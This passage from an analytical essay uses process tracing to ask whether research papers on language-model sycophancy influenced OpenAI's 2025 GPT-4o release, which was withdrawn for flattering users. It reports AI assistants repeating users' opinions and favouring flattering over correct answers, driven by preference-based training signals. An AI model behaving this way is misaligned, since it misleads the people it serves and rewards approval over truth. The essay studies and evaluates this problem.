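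In December 2022, Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinions back to them, a form of sycophancy, and that training on human feedback did not fix this. They released their test questions. In October 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five AI assistants, two of them OpenAI's, were sycophantic. They found that one cause was that people comparing answers sometimes preferred a convincing, flattering answer to a correct one, and the models that labs train to predict people's preferences sometimes scored the flattering answer higher too.

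OpenAI published an account of the failure, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The company said that none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Results from its standard tests and from a trial with a small number of users looked good, but some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

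If the research had influenced the release, the process would probably have included a test for sycophancy, or at least left a record of someone weighing the problem. There was no test. Suppose a test would be missing 5 per cent of the time if the research had influenced the decision and 90 per cent of the time if it had not. A prior probability of 0.3 that the research influenced the decision then falls to 0.02. The evidence also comes from OpenAI, which had no reason to make itself look less careful than it was.

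Process tracing can also test explanations for why the research had no effect. The evidence rules out the simplest one, that OpenAI didn't know about the problem. OpenAI wrote that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and in February 2025 the company had added a rule against sycophancy to its Model Spec. Whether or not the rule came from the papers, it shows that the company knew about the problem.

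Cost isn't a convincing explanation either. The published questions were free, and running them on a new model would have been cheap for a company of OpenAI's size. But someone would still have had to choose a test, set a passing score and decide that a failing score could stop a launch. That required a process nobody had set up, as did the new letters that American cities rarely adopted in DellaVigna and colleagues' study. OpenAI said it had research under way on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that this work had not yet become part of the release process.

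There is clearer evidence that commercial interest influenced the decision. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. A few testers had doubts about the model, but users in the trial liked it, and the company sided with the users. It could have done so without anyone choosing profit over safety, since users' approval is a sensible measure of most improvements to a chatbot.

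The trial of user preferences was the wrong way to detect flattery, and Sharma and colleagues had explained why. If people sometimes prefer flattery to the truth, a flattering model will do well in a trial that asks which model they prefer. This result implied that OpenAI should have given the favourable trial less weight and taken the testers' unease more seriously, but nobody seems to have made that connection in time.

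After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and in August 2025 it reported scores on one in its card for GPT-5. The timeline suggests that the incident prompted this change, though an evaluator who began with the card might credit the 2022 and 2023 papers. Those papers had been available for 28 and 18 months without OpenAI adding a release test, and it added one about three months after the incident. In Buck's terms, the incident raised the pressure on OpenAI above the inconvenience of adding a test.

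The papers may still have helped OpenAI fix the fault faster by naming it, explaining it and giving examples of how to measure it. But OpenAI built the GPT-5 test from conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, and it might have done so without the papers. The research made no detectable difference to the April release. It could plausibly have contributed to the GPT-5 test, and the people who wrote that test could probably say in a short interview whether it did.
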